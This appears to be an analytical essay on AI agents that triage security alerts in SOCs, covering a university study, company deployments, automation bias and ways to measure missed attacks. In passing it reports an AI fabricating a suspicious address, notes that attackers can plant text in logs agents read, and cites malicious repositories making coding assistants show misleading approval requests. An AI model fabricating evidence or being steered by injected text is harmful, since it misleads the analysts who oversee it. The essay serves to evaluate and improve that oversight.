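An AI's investigation saves time only if checking it is quicker than doing the work by hand. Let *m* be the time an investigation takes by hand, *c* the time spent waiting for the draft and checking it, and *q* the share of drafts the analyst discards and redoes. The average time with AI is then c + qm, which is shorter than *m* only when

c < (1 − q)m

Suppose an investigation takes 15 minutes by hand. Analysts discarded the text of 10 of 108 drafts, so *q* is about 9%, and waiting and checking must together take less than 13.6 minutes to save time. An analyst who repeats every lookup will probably exceed that. If good evidence reduces *c* to 6 minutes, the average falls to 7.4 minutes, about half the manual time.

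The first version of the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries in each tool. They had reason to be careful, since a language model can invent a result that looks real.

On 28 May the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the Companion looked something up, separate software opened the relevant web page and captured it. The model could produce only text, so it could not have invented the screenshots. An analyst could now confirm a result by looking at the screenshot.

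Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the nine weeks after. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of those 105. Median similarity rose from 50% to 96.7%, but the first figure comes from three tickets, so the researchers treat the comparison as descriptive. The increase in use is better evidence that the screenshots mattered.

Easier checking may be only part of the explanation. Analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports, so the new feature also did a tedious job for them. They might have welcomed it even if they never looked closely at the images.

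Screenshots also can't show whether a result is relevant. A screenshot of the lookup for the password-stealing malware would have been genuine but would have shown only that the malware existed. To find the error, an analyst had to notice that nothing connected the malware to the university's computer.

The Companion made a different kind of mistake on another ticket about a tunnel, by naming a suspicious address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address looked plausible because it matched the pattern in the alert. An analyst asked where it had come from and discovered that it was made up. It was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in the 108 tickets.

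A screenshot also can't show evidence that the AI never gathered. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which AI-written incident summaries also missed details. According to Hahn and colleagues, working with the model reduced analysts' effort and could make the summaries more readable and consistent. An analyst who has worked on an incident can spot a missing detail from memory. At the university, the Companion did the investigation, so analysts had to know what it should have checked to notice a gap. They sometimes did, and filled gaps by hand in 12 tickets.

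### How much time the Companion saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They timed each ticket from when the analyst loaded it into the Companion until the analyst closed it. No system recorded when analysts started work on tickets they handled manually, so the times for those tickets are the analysts' own estimates.

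| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for an unfamiliar case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20–30 for a complex one |

A3's figures suggest the Companion saved about half the time. A2's are compatible with anything from almost no saving to half. For A5, the Companion could have saved up to a third of the time if the tickets were mostly complex, but if they were mostly routine, they took more than twice as long with it.

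When asked afterwards, A2 said the Companion cut the time needed by about half, A3 said by about 40%, and A5 said by ten minutes per ticket. Such estimates can be very inaccurate, as they were for the novices in Microsoft's first Copilot trial.

The measurement could also understate the saving. The clock kept running if an analyst dealt with another alert or went home, so one ticket's recorded time was about five days. Medians reduce the effect of such cases but don't remove shorter interruptions. A2 also used some of the time saved to investigate in more depth, which could improve the work without making it faster.

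A real saving might therefore be five or ten minutes per ticket. That is much less than the delays at Capita or the HSE, but across a long queue it could let analysts reach later alerts sooner. The researchers did not measure time in the queue or time to containment.

A shorter ticket time also doesn't show that checking became more efficient. In the formula, *c* falls if a screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result in seconds, but it also falls if the analyst stops reading the evidence.

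### Good work or weak checking?

Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets and added at least one screenshot of their own to 51. Banstola and colleagues take these edits, along with the discovery of the invented address, as reassurance that analysts did not trust the Companion too much.

The verdict table is less reassuring about missed attacks. Most of the changes resolved cases that the Companion had left uncertain. Among its definite verdicts, analysts overruled eight of the 30 malicious ones but accepted all 38 benign ones. Those benign verdicts may all have been correct, but participants in Microsoft's phishing trial showed automation bias by accepting wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

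The university's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. If 5% of the Companion's benign verdicts were wrong and analysts caught half of the mistakes, there would still be a 38% chance that analysts would overturn none of the benign verdicts in 38 tickets. The number of overturned verdicts depends on both the AI's accuracy and the analysts' vigilance, so it can't be used alone to measure either one.

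Experienced analysts could answer the question more fully by reinvestigating those 38 tickets without seeing the Companion's reports. At 15 minutes each, this would take nine and a half hours. Finding no attacks would not rule out a low error rate, but it would be much stronger evidence than the closing reports. Banstola and colleagues suggest independent re-examination as a next step.

The setting probably encouraged careful checking. The researchers gave access only to analysts the managers considered experienced, so that fewer mistakes would go unnoticed. Those analysts also used the experimental system at their own risk. Analysts might check less in a SOC that officially adopted such a tool and gave it to new recruits. The researchers were also studying a tool they had built themselves, for analysts who had become their colleagues.

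The Companion's mistakes may be equally specific to its setting. For most of the study it used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on one desktop-sized machine. A stronger model might not have treated background information as evidence, but it would still have needed to be given information about how many students use tunnels.

### What analysts ask for

The Companion gives a verdict on every ticket without being asked. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined what analysts requested from an AI that responded only to their queries. It covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

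| Request | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Explain, analyse or write a command | 31% |
| Write or edit text | 22% |
| Help with code or search patterns | 11% |

Only about 4% of queries asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer to see evidence and decide for themselves. They recommend that AI investigation tools show evidence by default and leave out the verdict.

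The analysts may have had more practical reasons for not asking. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data. Without the surrounding logs, it had little basis for judging an alert. Its explanations of commands also often flagged suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps, so analysts could get its opinion without asking for it. The study is therefore clearer about what analysts requested than about how GPT-4's answers influenced them.

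Usage was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct or made analysts faster.

Their recommendation might still be worth trying at the university. Without a benign verdict to accept, analysts would have to draw their own conclusion from the screenshots. The phishing trial suggests they might catch more of the AI's mistakes but also raise more false alarms. Losing the 40 uncertain verdicts would matter little, because analysts overruled most of them.

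### When checking becomes a habit to skip

The practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues rated over-reliance the highest of five risks of using language models in a SOC, mainly because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could miss an attack. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. They mentioned time pressure, fatigue, and that people feel less accountable for a decision they share with a machine.

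One SOC manager feared that people would get used to a tool that works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model was making decisions that nobody chose to give it. The manager was not describing an actual incident, and people who volunteer for interviews about language models may not be typical of the profession. But something similar could have started at the university, where A2 said near the end of the study, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

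Many of the practitioners wanted explanations and sources so that they could check a model's conclusions. Others doubted that this would be enough, because a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Some thought only experts could reliably spot such errors, which is a problem because other practitioners considered the models most useful to junior staff. The university SOC also trains students, and a student who learns triage by reviewing finished drafts gets less practice at deciding which evidence to look for, and therefore at noticing when some is missing.

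A majority also wanted language models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This is sensible if people check each case carefully, but if most warnings turn out to be harmless, analysts may learn to dismiss them as automatically as others approve a benign verdict. At the university, analysts closed 26 of the Companion's 40 uncertain cases as benign.

A SOC could not detect either habit just by tracking how often analysts overrule the AI. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking it. To tell the difference, managers would need to mix some tickets with known answers, such as recordings of past attacks, into the ordinary queue.

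## AI agents that investigate and close alerts under supervision

The university's agent could look up information but could not close tickets. Several technology companies now let AI agents close some alerts that no analyst has seen. Closing an alert doesn't disconnect anyone, as automatic containment can, so no employee calls the help desk when an agent closes an alert about a real attack. The mistake can therefore go unnoticed, even though closing alerts may look safer than containment.

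Most public accounts come from the companies' own engineers, and some of those companies sell the software they describe. The accounts are detailed about how the agents work but much less so about how often the agents are wrong.

### What the agents may do alone

Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes agents that investigate alerts while on-call engineers supervise them. A Director agent asks questions, and four Expert agents each search different data for answers: access records, cloud systems, source code and threat intelligence. A Critic agent scores each finding's credibility and passes the best ones back to the Director, which asks more questions or writes a report. Staff can watch the investigation on a dashboard and trace how the agents reached their conclusions. The account doesn't describe the agents closing alerts.

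TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain data, lets its agent close alerts that match low-risk patterns its engineers understand well. Jessurun and Franklin (2026), in *Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2*, report that the agent closed about 238 alerts in 30 days, or 17% of the total. The other 1,160 or so went to a person, along with the evidence the agent had gathered. Before an irreversible action, the agent posts a risk report with "Proceed" and "Cancel" buttons, and the action does not run until a person confirms it, a step that does not involve the language model.

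Databricks, a data-analytics company, gives its agents more freedom, but only over low-severity alerts. Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino, in *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*, describe 17 agents, each responsible for alerts from one source. Fixed rules first deal with 30–95% of the alerts, depending on the source. An agent then escalates, monitors or closes each of the rest. The system escalated 3.2% of more than 18,000 alerts, or roughly 580, for analysts to review.

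Elastic, which sells a SIEM and uses it in its own SOC, closes alerts at three points:

1. Up to 16 fixed queries check whether the activity came from known company systems. One match is enough to close the alert.
2. An Initial Triage agent receives information from more than 20 data sources. If it rates the alert a false positive with high confidence, the software closes it.
3. For the remaining alerts, specialised agents write factual reports without a verdict. A Final Review agent reads them, and the software closes the case if that agent is also highly confident of a false positive.

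All other cases go to an analyst, who sees the evidence, a timeline and recommended actions. The software records a reason for every automatic closure, so analysts can look it up later. According to a later Elastic post, AI closes 12% of cases on its own. That figure probably excludes alerts closed at the first two points, before a case exists.

| Company | Closed without a person | Sent to a person | Published measure of accuracy |
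|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | None described | Investigation reports | None |
| TRM Labs | Well-understood, low-risk alerts | All other alerts and any irreversible action | None |
| Databricks | Low-severity alerts that the system does not escalate | 3.2% of low-severity alerts | Escalated alerts were about 10 times as likely to be real as high- and medium-severity ones |
| Elastic | Query matches and high-confidence false positives | All other cases | 92% agreement with analysts |

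Fixed rules can also close alerts about real attacks. One query that Elastic published closes an alert if the same internet address had a low-risk login in the previous 24 hours, but as printed, it doesn't check whether that login belonged to the user in the alert. In the finance case, an attacker working through the employee's laptop would have the employee's internet address, so the employee's login that morning could close an alert about the attacker. Elastic's engineers choose which checks each detection rule uses, so they can leave this check out where it would be dangerous.

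Databricks also caps its agents' daily spending and the number of alerts they process. Once spending reaches the cap, the software marks the remaining alerts as skipped. The company's claim that agents review 100% of low-severity alerts is therefore true only on days when the agents stay within the limits. An attacker could set off thousands of harmless alerts to use up the budget, so skipped alerts should go to a person or wait until the next day.

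An agent can also keep an alert from reaching people without closing it, by lowering its severity. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that agents at Figma, a design-software company, reduced pages to on-call staff by 20% by doing this to some alerts. That is useful if the agents are right, but by one account, signals of a real attack at Hugging Face never received a high enough severity. Figma is more cautious about code, where the agents' proposed changes remain drafts by default.

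### Agreement with analysts is not a miss rate

When Elastic first used AI for triage, the AI's verdicts matched analysts' closing reasons only about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking a long, unreliable explanation took longer than investigating the alert. Elastic reports that agreement rose to 92% with the same model after engineers gave the agents more information, including instructions for each detection rule, details of the employee's job, and analysts' notes on cases from the same rule over the previous 30 days.

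Salesforce compared its agent's decisions with those of analysts on past cases and found about 95% agreement, according to Levi in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage*. Staff handle cases in which the agent has low confidence and spot-check automated outcomes.

Neither percentage shows how many attacks the agents missed. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, 48 of them false positives. An agent that dismissed all 50 alerts would agree with a perfect analyst 96% of the time and miss both attacks.

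Elastic's analysts can also see the AI's verdict before they choose a closing reason, so some of the agreement may come from analysts deferring to it. After the changes that raised agreement to 92%, Elastic added a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which fills in the notes and closes the case with one click. The button didn't cause that rise, but it makes any later rise harder to interpret.

A wrong closure can also affect future cases. Elastic instructs one of its agents to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth when looking for patterns. If an analyst accepts a wrong "false positive" verdict, the mistake becomes evidence for dismissing the next alert from the same rule. Salesforce can avoid comparing its agent with decisions the agent influenced by using cases that analysts decided before it existed, although those decisions still include the analysts' own mistakes.

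Databricks' figure is more informative about escalations, because analysts reviewed them. It does not cover the roughly 17,400 alerts that the system did not escalate. The company plans to have analysts review some of those too.

Databricks also says it saved more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days, equivalent to almost 40 people working full time. But its analysts had previously left most low-severity alerts uninvestigated, so the real benefit is that those alerts now get examined, not that analysts spend fewer hours on them.

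Other companies also report large time savings. Elastic claims its system completes a 30-minute investigation in under three minutes. Superhuman's *New Threats Demand New Approaches* says the company cut first-tier triage from 30–45 minutes per ticket to about four, and Figma says it resolves complex alerts about 70% faster. These speeds are plausible because software can run 20 queries much faster than a person can.

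### How much to trust an agent

The five-level framework from Mohsin and colleagues is one way to decide how much an agent may do alone, based on the task's complexity and risk and on analysts' trust. Automatic closure at Elastic, Databricks and TRM Labs resembles Level 3, where only uncertain cases go to an analyst. Irreversible actions at TRM Labs are at Level 2 because they require approval.

The difficulty is deciding how to measure trust, which is *T* in the framework's formula. Suppose a SOC uses the agent's rate of agreement with analysts. In the first section's example, a rise in agreement from 60% to 92% would increase the task's autonomy from 0.74 to about 0.95. That would take the task beyond the usual range for Level 3, even if the agent still missed every attack. For alert triage, trust should depend at least partly on how many real attacks the agent recognises.

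Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework in a cyber range, a simulated network for security exercises, using an assistant based on ChatGPT. They had developed it over two years with data from war games and exercises between attackers and defenders. They report less work for analysts and better coordination, but the demonstration did not involve analysts handling a live queue. A simulation also can't show whether analysts' trust stays appropriate after months of mostly correct verdicts.

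### Checking a random sample

A SOC that can't review every closure can review some of them. Let *p* be the share of closures that were really attacks. The chance that a random sample of *n* closures contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 300 closures turn out to contain no missed attack, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

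At 1,000 closures a day, a miss rate of 1% would mean ten missed attacks daily. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't rule out ten. For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation to the bound:

| Clean sample | Upper bound | Misses still possible at 1,000 closures a day | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 500 hours |
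| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days | 5,000 hours |

These bounds assume that reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. In Microsoft's phishing trial, participants caught 54% of attacks when they saw wrong verdicts from the agent and 83% when they did not. At those rates, if reviewers found no attacks in a sample of 300 closures, the agent could still be missing up to 18 attacks a day in the first case and 12 in the second.

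Sampling is weak mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent closed every alert at the large SOC cited by Ndichu and colleagues, where about 0.01% of alerts were linked to real attacks. A random sample of 300 closures would contain no attacks 97% of the time, so an agent that missed every attack would usually pass the check. The 1% bound on mistaken closures would still be correct, because only 0.01% of closures would be mistakes, but it wouldn't show what share of attacks the agent had closed, which is what the SOC needs to know.

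Reviewing the riskiest closures more often can help find missed attacks. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 closures involve administrator accounts, and those 50 include half the missed attacks. Reviewing all 50 could find half the misses, while reviewing 50 closures at random would find only 5% of them on average. But the SOC has to guess where the misses are, so part of the sample should stay random. The SOC should also start a new sample whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because the old results came from a different system.

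If an agent closes few alerts, reviewers may not need to sample its closures. At ten minutes each, engineers at TRM Labs could review all 238 monthly closures in about 40 hours.

### Planting attacks with known answers

Real attacks are scarce, so a SOC can test the agent by adding recorded attacks to the queue or by safely imitating an attacker on a test computer. Because the SOC knows which alerts come from these attacks, it can count how many the agent wrongly closes.

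If the SOC plants 60 attacks and the agent escalates all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such attacks is about 5%. If 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, analysts would have to review about 600,000 randomly sampled alerts to find 60, which would take 100,000 hours at ten minutes per alert.

The result applies only to attacks like those in the test. An agent may escalate 60 recordings of well-known malware and still miss an intruder who uses a stolen password and ordinary administrative tools. The test should therefore include attacks that leave few obvious signs, as well as techniques that the SOC's analysts have only recently learned about.

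Planted tests can also mislead an agent that uses information from past alerts, as Elastic's and Figma's do. If the records show that an earlier alert was a test, the agent might dismiss a real attack that looks the same. The SOC should keep test results out of the history the agent consults, while still making sure that people responding to a planted alert don't shut down a real service.

Where the SOC inserts the test also determines what it covers. A recorded alert placed in the queue tests triage but not detection. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes a Google product that can check detection rules with synthetic events. Such a check can show whether a rule raises an alert, but not whether an agent would then wrongly close it.

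TRM Labs runs more than 1,100 tests before each change to its agent's software and adds another after every production incident. The tests cover the agent's performance, availability and security, and can stop old faults from returning. They don't replace testing whether the agent recognises a varied set of attacks.

### Can people approve everything?

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that a SOC can't find enough people to approve every action. Elastic's SOC triages tens of thousands of alerts a month. If the number were 30,000 and each approval took one minute, approvals would occupy about three people full time. Ten-minute approvals, which would allow a real check, would occupy about 30. Many organisations would probably settle for one-minute approvals to avoid hiring that many people.

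Human approval can become a formality. Elastic's one-click button lets an analyst accept an AI verdict in seconds, and nearly half of the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial accepted a planted mistake. Even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong action if the screen is misleading. InfoQ reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found that malicious code repositories could make six AI coding assistants show users a harmless-looking approval request.

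Some supporters also warn that attackers may soon gain similar tools. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a post in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman describes using AI for continuous alert triage and automated response. He urges other organisations to act before open-weight models, which anyone can download, become similarly capable.

These are good reasons not to require approval for everything, but they don't justify full autonomy. TRM Labs requires approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. Salesforce has not yet extended its agent to containment, and Levi says automating such actions will need strong safeguards. Even Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, which promotes the "autonomous SOC", leaves the final decision to people.

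### Local context and early mistakes

Opponents of full autonomy say that agents lack local knowledge. Databricks' first attempt supports this claim. The company put all the alert data into a single prompt, and the model escalated half of the alerts because it couldn't identify what was normal for each source. Elastic's early results were poor for a similar reason.

But both companies improved their results by supplying the missing information, so this is partly an engineering problem. Databricks gave its agents information about the usual false positives for each alert type and six months of history for the user concerned. With that history, an agent sometimes escalated a weak alert because it was the user's third or fourth suspicious one.

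Someone has to write that knowledge down and keep it current. Elastic warns that an alert will skip some checks if engineers haven't labelled its detection rule correctly. An agent also can't look up something nobody has recorded, such as a security tool that colleagues of one SOC's analysts installed without telling anyone. A human analyst may not know about it either, but can ask other teams.

The opponents' second objection is that early mistakes spread through an investigation. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and later steps don't catch earlier errors. If the errors are independent, the whole investigation is right only 60% of the time. With steps that are right 98% of the time, this rises to 82%.

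Slack's first prototype sometimes accepted a convenient explanation too quickly. Telling it to question its evidence had mixed success, so Slack made the questioning a separate task, which the Critic now performs. In one investigation, an Expert judged that a program was handling login credentials safely. The Critic found that the credentials were exposed, and the Director redirected the investigation.

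According to daily.dev's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, which summarises a later Slack post, about 26% of 170,000 findings scored below the Critic's threshold for plausibility. The Critic is also a language model and can reject a sound finding or accept a false one, so this figure isn't an error rate. Even so, many doubtful findings would probably have reached the Director without the Critic.

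Elastic's design may be more vulnerable to an early omission because its later agents rely on the same collection of background information instead of repeating the queries. The Final Review agent can use only the case and a library of Elastic's threat research, a restriction meant to stop it from inventing facts or starting its own investigation. If an earlier agent left out an important connection, the final agent can't go back to the logs to find it. An analyst could, but won't see the case if the software closes it.

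Attackers can also write text into the logs that an agent reads.

### What junior analysts still learn

The evidence that agents erode junior analysts' skills is weaker, because none of these companies reports testing its analysts' unaided accuracy before and after introducing agents. The concern is still reasonable. Slack's engineers already know how to investigate as they move from gathering evidence to supervising the agents that gather it, but a new recruit, like the university's students, would be learning from finished investigations.

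Some skills could also improve. Databricks' analysts receive escalated alerts that are much more likely to be real than those in the usual queue. In the experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained on a higher share of threats were later better at detecting them. Junior analysts might therefore become better at recognising attacks while losing practice at finding the evidence.

A SOC could preserve that practice by having junior analysts investigate some of the agent's closed alerts from scratch, without seeing its verdict. If six analysts each did five a week, they would complete a sample of 300 in ten weeks. A senior analyst would need to check some of their work, because a junior analyst may miss the same attack as the agent.

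### What would have happened to the alert otherwise

How accurate an agent must be depends on what it replaces. Databricks' analysts rarely looked at low-severity alerts, so an agent that recognised half of the attacks among them could still be an improvement. If analysts were investigating those alerts and recognising 80% of the attacks, the same agent would make detection worse, unless they used the time it saved to find more attacks elsewhere.

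Comparing the cost of review with the cost of a missed attack sets a very demanding standard for leaving closures unreviewed. Suppose ten minutes of an analyst's time costs £5 and a missed attack costs £200,000. If reviewers recognised every attack, reviewing a closure would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 1 in 40,000. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below this, the SOC would need a random sample of about 120,000 closures containing no attacks, which would take 20,000 hours to review.

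But a SOC whose analysts are already busy can't buy another ten minutes of their time for £5. It has to take those minutes from another alert, so analysts should prioritise the alerts most likely to reveal an attack. At Databricks, that means starting with the about 580 alerts the system escalated, then using any remaining time to check a sample of the other 17,400.
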